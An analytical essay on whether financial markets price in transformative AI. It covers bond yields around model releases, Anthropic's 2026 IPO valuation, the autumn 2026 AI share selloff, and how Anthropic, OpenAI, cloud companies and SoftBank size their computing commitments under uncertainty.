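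Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If growth brings new goods that people want badly, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, extra money will still be very valuable in a rich future, so people will keep saving. They also note that rates might not move if people care only about how much they consume compared with others. Neither exception applies to the prospect of extinction, which would still raise rates.

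### What bond yields do when developers release models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real (inflation-adjusted) yields also fell.

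Many other things move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi drew random sets of dates 5,000 times, with as many dates in each year as the actual releases, and measured how often they produced equally large changes. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a chance result was about 4%, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. For windows of 30 days it was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

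They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 releases that suggested faster progress.

This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts if faster AI means faster growth. Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth to people who hold risky assets, as in Maresca's model, and leave those who buy safe bonds expecting to consume less.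 The gains may also go to wealthy people who save a large share of their income and want safe assets, or may improve the government's finances and make its debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight ones. One possible reason is that closed models concentrate the gains in fewer hands. In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, the bond manager PIMCO interprets the evidence to mean that AI may help bonds for some years by increasing precautionary saving and improving government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run.

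There is moderately good evidence that bond investors respond to AI, but it is still unclear why. An investor who expects rapid growth and bets against bonds could easily lose money each time a strong new model confirms the forecast.

### Real yields in December 2026

Real yields have risen over the past year. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) puts the ten-year real yield at 2.90% on 4 December 2026. The nominal ten-year yield was 5.01%, up 0.90 points in a year, and all of that increase came from the real yield. A ten-year bond with a single payment loses about 8% of its value if its real yield rises from 2.0% to 2.9%, so a bet on higher real rates would have made money.

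The rise may not reflect a growing belief in transformative AI, because the implied chance depends on the normal real yield, which nobody knows precisely enough. The calculation above turns 2.90% into a 12% chance of explosive growth in five years if the normal yield is 2%, but about 5% if the normal yield is now 2.5%. AI also isn't the only thing that changes the normal yield. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on it, but one of those policymakers also argued that tariffs were pushing it strongly downwards.

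More ordinary explanations fit the timing at least as well. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the increase in ten-year yields since 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, was in real yields. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an analysis by the economist Tom Lawler in which three models attribute much of the year's rise to higher expectations for short-term interest rates.

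If investors expected explosive growth to start in about five years, ten-year yields should have risen well above two-year yields. In the table, a 10% chance of such growth raises the ten-year yield by 0.8 points and leaves the two-year yield unchanged. In early December the actual gap was 0.21 points, with the two-year yield at 4.86%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Investors may have expected short-term rates to fall later, which would narrow the gap, but these yields can be explained without a large role for AI.

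### Working backwards from a share price

A share price depends on a company's future profits, so an investor can calculate how fast the company must grow to justify it. The calculation needs a required return, a future profit margin and a future price-earnings ratio, which is a company's total value divided by its yearly profit. The growth rate that the price assumes is then

growth = [P · (1 + k)ⁿ / (M · m · R)]^(1/n) − 1

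Here P is the company's total value today, k is the yearly return that investors require, n is the number of years, M is the price-earnings ratio at the end, m is the profit margin at the end, and R is today's yearly revenue.

Anthropic (2026), for example, announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its stock market listing. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The share price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the valuation was well above the $965 billion at which private investors had valued Anthropic in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. When trading began the next day, the shares opened 34% higher (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), at about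 $111, which values the company at roughly $2 trillion.

If investors require a return of 12% a year because Anthropic is risky, its value has to grow from $1.5 trillion to $2.64 trillion in five years. If it is by then a mature company worth 25 times its annual profit, it needs a profit of $106 billion, which requires revenue of $423 billion at a 25% margin. Its annualised revenue was $81 billion in October, so revenue has to grow 5.2-fold, or 39% a year for five years.

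| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in five years | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $423 billion | 39% |
| Opening price instead of listing price | $567 billion | 48% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $705 billion | 54% |
| Profit margin of 40% | $264 billion | 27% |
| Worth 20 times profit | $529 billion | 46% |
| Required return of 20% | $597 billion | 49% |

The margin matters most in this table and is hard to predict. All these figures are slightly too low, because Anthropic will probably issue new shares to employees, which will reduce each existing share's portion of the profit.

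Professional investors typically expect Anthropic to have revenue of $120 billion to $200 billion at the end of 2027. From the middle of that range, revenue would need to grow about 27% a year for four more years to justify the listing price. That is fast for such a large company, but it doesn't require superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If half of that were Anthropic's, it would reach the revenue needed for 2031 about four years early, and on the same margin and price-earnings ratio it would already be worth $3.1 trillion. The shares should therefore look cheap to someone who believes Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the typical professional forecast gives no clear reason to think they are.

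Even a careful calculation of this kind doesn't show how likely investors think any one outcome is. The $2.64 trillion could come from general confidence in steady growth, or it could be the average of a 25% chance that Anthropic is worth $10 trillion and a 75% chance that it is worth $190 billion. In the second case, other investors have already considered the optimist's scenario and think it less likely than the optimist does. The optimist then needs more than a vivid description of the scenario to justify putting its probability above 25%.

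### Which scenarios help which assets

A forecast that AI will improve quickly isn't enough to decide what to buy, because the same progress can help some assets and hurt others.

| Assets | What would help | What would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | developers keep buying more computing power | customers design their own chips, or cut spending |
| Memory | demand grows faster than factories can expand | new factories catch up, or models need less memory |
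| Power and data centres | electricity stays scarce | limits on construction, or a fall in demand |
| AI developers | a lasting lead over rivals | cheap rival models, or government seizure |
| Software companies | AI cuts their costs and customers stay | AI lets customers and rivals build substitutes |
| Government bonds | weak growth, or anxious saving | explosive growth, or fear of extinction |
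| Land and commodities | AI replaces labour but not land | higher real interest rates |

The first three groups sell to AI developers and cloud companies, so they gain from spending on AI whether or not that spending is profitable. They lose when it slows, even if models continue to improve. Memory is particularly volatile because chips from different makers are close substitutes. In a shortage, prices rise steeply, manufacturers build factories, and prices fall when the factories open.

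Cheap open-weight models would probably hurt AI developers by lowering the prices they could charge, but might help chip makers if customers used AI much more. Better algorithms could help a leading developer and hurt chip makers for a time, because the developer could serve its customers with fewer chips. An investor who expects AI to improve mainly through better algorithms would therefore favour different shares from one who expects progress to come mainly from larger data centres.

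Chow and colleagues consider the effect of transformative AI on the stock market as a whole ambiguous. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Governments might take over a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. That company might also not be listed on a stock exchange, though this matters less now that Anthropic is listed.

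Higher interest rates are a further problem, because they reduce what future profits are worth today. For a steady stream of profits that starts at D a year and grows at a rate g for ever, the value is

value = D / (r − g)

If r follows the interest-rate formula plus a risk premium, faster growth raises both r and g. If ρ and the risk premium add up to 4% and σ is 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 5% lowers the value from about 17 times yearly profit to 11 times. If σ is 2, the same change raises it from 33 times to 67, and if σ is exactly 1, it stays at 25. Faster growth can therefore lower average share prices when σ is below 1, even when it raises profits. One sentence in the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues has this rule backwards, though the draft's example is correct.

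The same formula applies to land, with rent in place of profit. A plot that earns $1,000 a year in rent is worth $50,000 if the discount rate is 3% and rents grow by 1% a year. If AI makes rents grow by 4% but raises the discount rate to 8%, the plot is worth only $25,000. This helps explain why people who agree that AI will be powerful disagree about land. Chow and colleagues think its value could soar if AI can replace workers but not land. Aschenbrenner expects property, gold and the chip maker Nvidia to lose value, and favours Anthropic and robots, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

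Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance. A translator who fears losing work to AI could hold them, hoping they will rise if the work disappears. Andrews and Farboodi cite research in which such hedging is one reason AI progress might raise share prices. Buyers who want insurance accept a lower average return, so an investor who doesn't need it may find the price unattractive even if everyone's forecasts are correct.

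### Software shares after AI releases

Software companies were the clearest case in 2026 of AI progress hurting share prices. On 30 January Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do specialised office work, including reviewing contracts. On 3 February investors sold shares in companies that provide software and data to professionals. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, fell about 16% that day, and its competitor RELX fell about 14%. On 23 February IBM fell about 13% after Anthropic described how its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM's machines.

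A 16% fall in the share price could mean that investors went from ignoring the danger to believing there was a 16% chance that AI would make the company worthless, or that they now expected every future year's profit to be 16% lower. Investors could believe either even if the new product can't replace the company's service today. When a company's value depends mainly on profits many years away, a small change in the chance of long-term decline can cause a fall this large.

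The releases may not have been the only cause. IBM's fall came just after Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI destroys office jobs by 2028. The scenario alarmed many investors, although Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls it "famous but flawed". Legal publishers own material that a general model can't simply generate, and large customers change systems slowly. An investor betting against such a company needs to forecast how many customers will leave and when, which a model's test scores don't measure.

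### The fall in AI shares from October 2026

Shares in the companies that supply AI developers also fell in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. In the week to 16 October it fell 4.5%, while the Dow Jones index of large established companies rose 0.7%. In *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied*, Sterling (2026) reports that makers of chips, servers and storage had one of their worst weeks of the year, while oil producers, drug makers and grocery suppliers had one of their best.

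On 22 October the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell 6.7%. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) links the fall to doubts about whether heavy spending on AI would pay off. Shares in some smaller companies that rent out computing power fell much further over the whole of October, with SharonAI losing 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

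The worst day was 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. The chip index fell 12.25%, its largest fall since March 2020, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. American shares lost about $3.2 trillion in value, according to 金融界's *华尔街一夜蒸发3.2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The table combines figures from that report and 每日经济新闻's *纳指收盘大跌5.5% AI产业链遭重挫* (2026).

| Group | Falls on 5 November |
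|---|---|
| Memory and storage | Sandisk 22%, Western Digital 17%, Micron 17% |
| Optical and network equipment | Lumentum 18%, Marvell 16%, Corning 12% |
| Processors | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9% |
| Cloud computing | Nebius 14%, CoreWeave 9%, Oracle 7% |

Many reports blamed the elections. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, counts 41 ballot measures on slowing data centre construction, most of which passed, and describes fears that new Democratic governors would pause building. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, also points to the Democrats' victory. The order of events partly supports this explanation, because the companies most exposed to building limits fell first. On 4 November, the day after the vote, the power producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment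 for data centres, fell 13%, while the Dow rose 3%.

But the elections can't explain the falls in October, and some of the companies that pay for data centres rose on 4 November. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* also cites high valuations as a cause. Qualcomm and Arm, two chip designers, fell after weak earnings reports. Concern was also growing about how much the industry was borrowing.

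Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation, at least for the October falls. They should have hurt most shares, yet the Dow rose while AI suppliers fell. The ten-year yield also fell on 22 October, to 4.96%.

None of these explanations was that AI had stopped improving. In the same weeks, METR finished its investigation and concluded that Anthropic was probably making progress about twice as fast as before. An investor could have forecast that result correctly and still lost a fifth of their Sandisk investment in one day.

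When share prices depend on rapid growth, relatively small news can cause large falls. If investors discount a company's profits at 9% a year and expect them to grow by 5% a year for ever, the company is worth 25 times its yearly profit. If they lower expected growth to 4.5%, it is worth 22.2 times, a fall of 11%. Either a moderate chance of limits on data centres or slightly lower spending by a few large customers could justify such a change, so the size of the fall doesn't show which explanation is correct.

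Shares fell further after Nvidia's chief executive left and recovered part of the loss when he returned. In early December the S&P 500 was at about 7,290, according to market figures published with Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). That was still about 5% below its close on 4 November.

### Slow markets or overpaying enthusiasts

People who follow AI closely often argue that investors are slow to understand it. Past forecasts give them some support, since even superforecasters underestimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's value also rose by more than half in the six months between its May funding round and its listing. If investors had fully expected the company's growth over that period, its value should have risen only by the ordinary return for the risk, or about 6% over six months at 12% a year.

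But one company's rise is weak evidence that investors in general were too cautious. Anthropic was among the most successful AI companies, and anyone who picks a winner in hindsight will find that its earlier price was too low. Shareholders in SharonAI, another AI company, lost money in October, which suggests that they had paid too much.

The 34% jump at Anthropic's opening isn't clear evidence either. Banks often price new shares below what buyers would pay, so that the sale succeeds. Also, only about 5% of the company was sold. When so few shares are available, the most enthusiastic buyers can set the price, whether or not they are right, and sceptics find it hard to borrow shares to sell short. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that investors paid more than expected despite worries about an AI bubble.

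Prices react quickly to AI news, which suggests that investors are not ignoring it. Legal publishers' shares fell within days of a new product for lawyers. In the study by Andrews and Farboodi, bond yields began to fall before the models' release dates, possibly because some people had tried the models early. But prices can react quickly and still move by the wrong amount. Investors might sell every software company after a release because they cannot yet tell which ones will suffer, leaving the better companies underpriced for a while.

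Both claims can be true of different assets. By autumn 2026, the share prices of memory and computing suppliers depended on years of rapid growth, and many shareholders had bought them because of AI. Bond yields were consistent with only a small chance of explosive growth. Someone confident of such growth might therefore disagree with the market more about bonds than about chip shares. But if Maresca's model is right, a bet against bonds would lose money even if the growth happened, so the investor also needs a view on who will receive the gains.

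## How companies commit money before demand is known

Unlike an investor deciding whether to buy shares, AI developers and cloud companies often can't wait for more evidence about AI. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and they have to order its chips and electricity early too. A company makes a *capacity commitment* when it signs a contract for computing power, or invests in it, before knowing the demand. It has to turn customers away if it orders too little, and pays for machines that earn nothing if it orders too much.

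### The standard ordering rule

Economists call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the loss on each unit the company is short, Co the loss on each unit it can't sell, and F(q) the probability that demand falls below an order of q units. If the company orders one more unit, it avoids a loss of Cu when demand is high and suffers a loss of Co when demand is low. The extra unit is therefore worth ordering as long as

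Cu · (1 − F(q)) > Co · F(q)

The two sides become equal, and the company should stop, when

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a missing unit costs a company three times as much as an unsold one, the company should order at the 75th percentile of its demand forecast. It should then expect to run short one time in four, so a shortage doesn't prove that it ordered badly.

Suppose a developer pays $10 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing capacity and earns $40 billion from it if customers use it all. Each gigawatt of demand it can't serve costs it $30 billion in lost profit, and each idle gigawatt costs it $10 billion. The developer's median forecast is that customers will need 4 gigawatts, with about a two-thirds chance that they will need between 2 and 8. The 75th percentile is then 6.4 gigawatts, or 60% more than the median.

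The basic rule leaves out bankruptcy, in which a developer's owners lose all its future profits as well as the money spent on idle machines. If those profits are worth $200 billion and each extra gigawatt raises the chance of bankruptcy by four percentage points, each gigawatt ordered adds $8 billion in expected cost. The developer should then order only up to the 55th percentile of forecast demand, since (30 − 8) ÷ 40 = 0.55.

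Competition has the opposite effect, because a customer who can't get enough capacity may move to a rival and stay there. If that costs the developer another $30 billion in later profit for each missing gigawatt, Cu doubles to $60 billion.

| What the developer takes into account | Percentile | Order |
|---|---|---|
| This year's profit only | 75th | 6.4 gigawatts |
| Also the risk of bankruptcy | 55th | 4.4 gigawatts |
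| Also customers lost to rivals, but not bankruptcy | 86th | 8.4 gigawatts |
| Both | 74th | 6.3 gigawatts |

Two developers with the same forecast could therefore sensibly place very different orders. But sensible orders can add up to too much capacity. If three companies each build enough to serve half the market, the industry has 50% more capacity than it can sell, even if all three forecast total demand correctly.

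A developer that can rent capacity at short notice has less reason to order early. If it can rent a missing gigawatt for 50% more than the usual price, being a gigawatt short costs $5 billion instead of $30 billion. Ignoring bankruptcy and rivals, the best order under the rule is then the 33rd percentile, or about 3 gigawatts. Renting late works only if somebody has capacity to spare, and in a boom every developer may run short at once.

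### How Amodei decides how much to buy

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has explained this decision in public more fully than most chief executives. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. Amodei said he could not order $1 trillion a year of computing on that forecast, because Anthropic would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, enough to cover a quarter of the bill.

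The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that someone who expects AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within one to three years should buy far more computing. Amodei replied that Anthropic could then go bankrupt if such AI arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Patel also argued that it would matter if a competitor bought $1 trillion of computing instead of $300 billion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

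Both positions fit the ordering rule. Patel was concerned about falling behind, and Amodei about the company failing before the forecast came true. Amodei's position is more persuasive for a developer with few other sources of income, which would still have to pay its bills if the forecast came true a year late.

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of capacity it could afford even in the 10th percentile scenario, meaning one with only a 10% chance of a worse result. He added that its room for error depended on its profit margins. In the example above, the 10th percentile of demand is 1.6 gigawatts. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that brings in $66 billion, enough to pay for 6.6 gigawatts of capacity if the developer has no other costs. If competition halves the price, the same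 demand pays for only 3.3 gigawatts, so an order that was safe when the developer signed the contract can become dangerous even if demand doesn't change.

A developer can use idle capacity to train better models, so the money spent on it is not entirely lost. Amodei illustrated this with a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it to serve customers and half for research, and earns $3 in revenue for every $1 it spends on computing for customers. The middle row of the table shows his example, and the other rows apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

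| Computing used by customers | Left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion | $125 billion |

On this account, a developer makes a large profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. One profitable year therefore does not prove that the business is sound, since the developer may have had too little computing left to train its next model. Amodei also sees diminishing returns to research. Raising research's share of spending from 50% to 70% makes the training budget only 1.4 times as large, so the additional $20 billion may do more good elsewhere.

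At the conference, Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion. By October it was running at $81 billion a year, slightly ahead of the tenfold path that he had said Anthropic's purchases would not fully cover. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei blamed the unexpected growth for Anthropic's difficulties with computing, which led it to rent a data centre from Elon Musk, a competitor.

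To cover the shortage, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Anthropic doesn't say how much more, but even a 13% premium would have cost about as much as the quarter's entire operating loss. Still, Anthropic could afford its mistake, and it might not have been able to if it had ordered for tenfold growth and demand had only doubled.

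### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's commitments grew quickly after it saw this demand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the total from the 10 November filing, most of it for computing and supporting infrastructure.

| When the costs fall | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
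| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

The $900.9 billion total is about eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but half of it falls after 2030. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If computing continues to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic will need revenue of about $200 billion a year to support them. That is two and a half times the October level, and at the top of the range that professional investors typically expect for the end of 2027. The plan therefore requires strong growth but not superintelligence. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand in October, before the stock market listing, at $131 billion, almost twice the first year's commitments.

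However, Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that in June they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 1.2% of what Anthropic has now committed to spend. Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years. It warns in the filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects revenue growth to slow.

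Fixed costs magnify the effect of revenue changes on profit. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the costs the company had agreed to in advance. If a company has revenue of $100 and fixed costs of $80, a 20% rise in revenue doubles its profit from $20 to $40, while a 20% fall reduces its profit to zero.

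Some commitments are much firmer than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion that Anthropic has committed to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only as the cloud companies deliver it, so a late data centre also delays payment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, identifies another $213.8 billion that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to cancel, or that depends on a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027.

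The agreements with SpaceX are the most flexible. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors estimates the full cost of two such agreements at about $3.1 billion a month, and says notice can be given from January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. After that, Anthropic is committed to about three months of fees, or $9 billion. But SpaceX can also leave, and could withdraw the capacity before Anthropic's long-term suppliers deliver a replacement.

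Anthropic's total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anyone who compares two developers by their headline totals first has to check which payments each total includes, when they fall due and who can cancel them.

Anthropic owns little of this equipment, though *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases,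 so it is betting that it will still need the electricity after it has replaced the chips several times.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI made larger commitments earlier and on less revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That average was almost nine times the annualised revenue of just over $20 billion that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of 2025. Altman expected revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

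CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had given investors a smaller target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so the reduction is smaller than it looks. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, about 30% below the earlier average. Nvidia and OpenAI also changed a plan they had announced in September 2025, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips. Sources notes that the companies had still not signed a final agreement that December, and in February Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round. An investor who had counted the full $100 billion as certain demand for chips, or as money OpenAI already had, would have been wrong.

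At the December conference Amodei criticised unnamed companies for "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks. Sources took him to mean OpenAI. Amodei has an obvious interest in making a competitor look careless, and Anthropic has since made very large commitments of its own. But Anthropic made them after a large rise in its revenue, whereas OpenAI announced most of its plans before it had comparable revenue.

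The largest cloud companies can take more risk because they have other profitable businesses. In February 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Even these companies now seek outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, while some business customers were reconsidering how much they spent on AI.

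Their executives justify the spending with arguments that closely match the terms of the ordering rule. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said in 2024 that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much, partly because the company could use surplus data centres for its other services, which lowers Co. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse, which implies a high Cu. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in February 2026 that customers were using new capacity as fast as Amazon could install it.

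Jassy's argument is the easiest to check, because unused capacity would eventually show up in Amazon's results. But strong demand today is only limited evidence about demand in two years, when the data centres Amazon is ordering now will open. Pichai's argument weakens as spending grows. Alphabet can find other uses for a few spare buildings, but probably not for $100 billion of spare AI chips, particularly if its competitors are trying to get rid of theirs. Zuckerberg's argument could justify almost any amount, since nobody can measure how much a company would lose by reaching superintelligence late.

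### SoftBank's bet on superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, bases some of the largest investments in AI on an explicit forecast about the capability gap. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, he predicted that AI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years, and said SoftBank existed to bring this about. In October 2024 he put the date at 2035 and estimated that the technology would need $9 trillion in investment, 200 million chips and 400 gigawatts of electricity.

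The forecast is hard to test because nobody has a scale on which one mind can be 10,000 times as intelligent as another. An investor's return depends much less on how intelligent the technology is than on who receives the money, and when. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a technology that did 5% of the world's work could be worth more than $5 trillion a year whether it was ten times or 10,000 times as intelligent as a person. At that value, $9 trillion might be a reasonable price. An investor who requires 10% a year needs to get back 2.6 times the stake after ten years but 4.2 times after fifteen, so if the technology arrives five years late, the payoff has to be 60% larger.

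Son invested on a matching scale. In January 2025 SoftBank, OpenAI and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, with Son as chairman. SoftBank also bought the chip designer Ampere for $6.5 billion, and it already owned most of Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone. Its largest investment is in OpenAI. 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report, puts SoftBank's investment at $54.6 billion at the end of September 2026 and the cumulative total at $64.6 billion. 每日经济新闻's *软银上半财年由盈转亏，OpenAI累计投资达646亿美元* (2026) gives the same total.

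SoftBank did not have that much cash, so it sold shares in T-Mobile, issued bonds and borrowed against its Arm shares. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. Son later said he had cried over the sale and made it only because he needed money for OpenAI and other projects. SoftBank had sold an earlier Nvidia stake of nearly 5% in 2019, before most of that company's rise. In March 2026 it arranged a one-year loan of $40 billion, mainly to invest in OpenAI. Son's forecast runs to 2035, but SoftBank has to repay or replace that loan in 2027, so it could have to sell assets at a bad time even if it is right about superintelligence.

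SoftBank made a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the quarter to September 2025, mostly because of a rise in the estimated value of its OpenAI stake, which it had not sold. In the same quarter a year later, it lost ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion), its first quarterly loss in nearly two years, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion. SoftBank lost ¥768 billion over the half-year, compared with a profit of ¥2.92 trillion a year earlier, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

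SoftBank lost $3.7 billion, equal to about half of its net loss for the quarter, when it changed its plans for buying power equipment for American data centres. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, explained that the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, Dow Jones reports. Ordering early protects a company from a shortage, but it means choosing equipment before the data centre plans are final.

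Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, reports that SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year, even after rising nearly 14% on the day of the results. The company published the results after trading closed, and the next morning the shares fell by as much as 11%. Son's forecast for 2035 may still be right, and the OpenAI stake could still pay for everything else. But the stake's value depends on what other investors will pay for OpenAI, so SoftBank will probably be able to borrow less when confidence in AI falls. If it owes $20 for every $100 of assets and the assets lose a third of their value, its debt rises from 20% to 30% of their value without any new borrowing.

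### Bonds, circular financing and the Bank of England

Much of the industry now relies on borrowed money. Reuters (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. These companies earn enough from other businesses to make repayment likely. Smaller data centre companies have less other income and often borrow against a contract with a single developer. If that developer can't pay, the data centre company may be unable to repay the bank.

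In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker sells $20 billion of chips, and $5 billion of that money came from its own investments in the buyers. All $20 billion may be genuine sales, but only $15 billion is evidence that anyone other than the chip maker wants to pay for AI. If the customers fail, the chip maker loses future sales as well as its investment.

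Several of Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. In May 2026 it announced a funding round that included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon, and money from the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Amazon's $5 billion would cover less than 5% of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon, so nearly all the money must come from elsewhere. Zinner points out that some of the companies Anthropic pays for computing also lend to it.

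*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. It also reports that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. A cloud company that owns shares in one of its AI customers can therefore report higher sales and investment gains from that customer in a good year, and lose both in a bad one.

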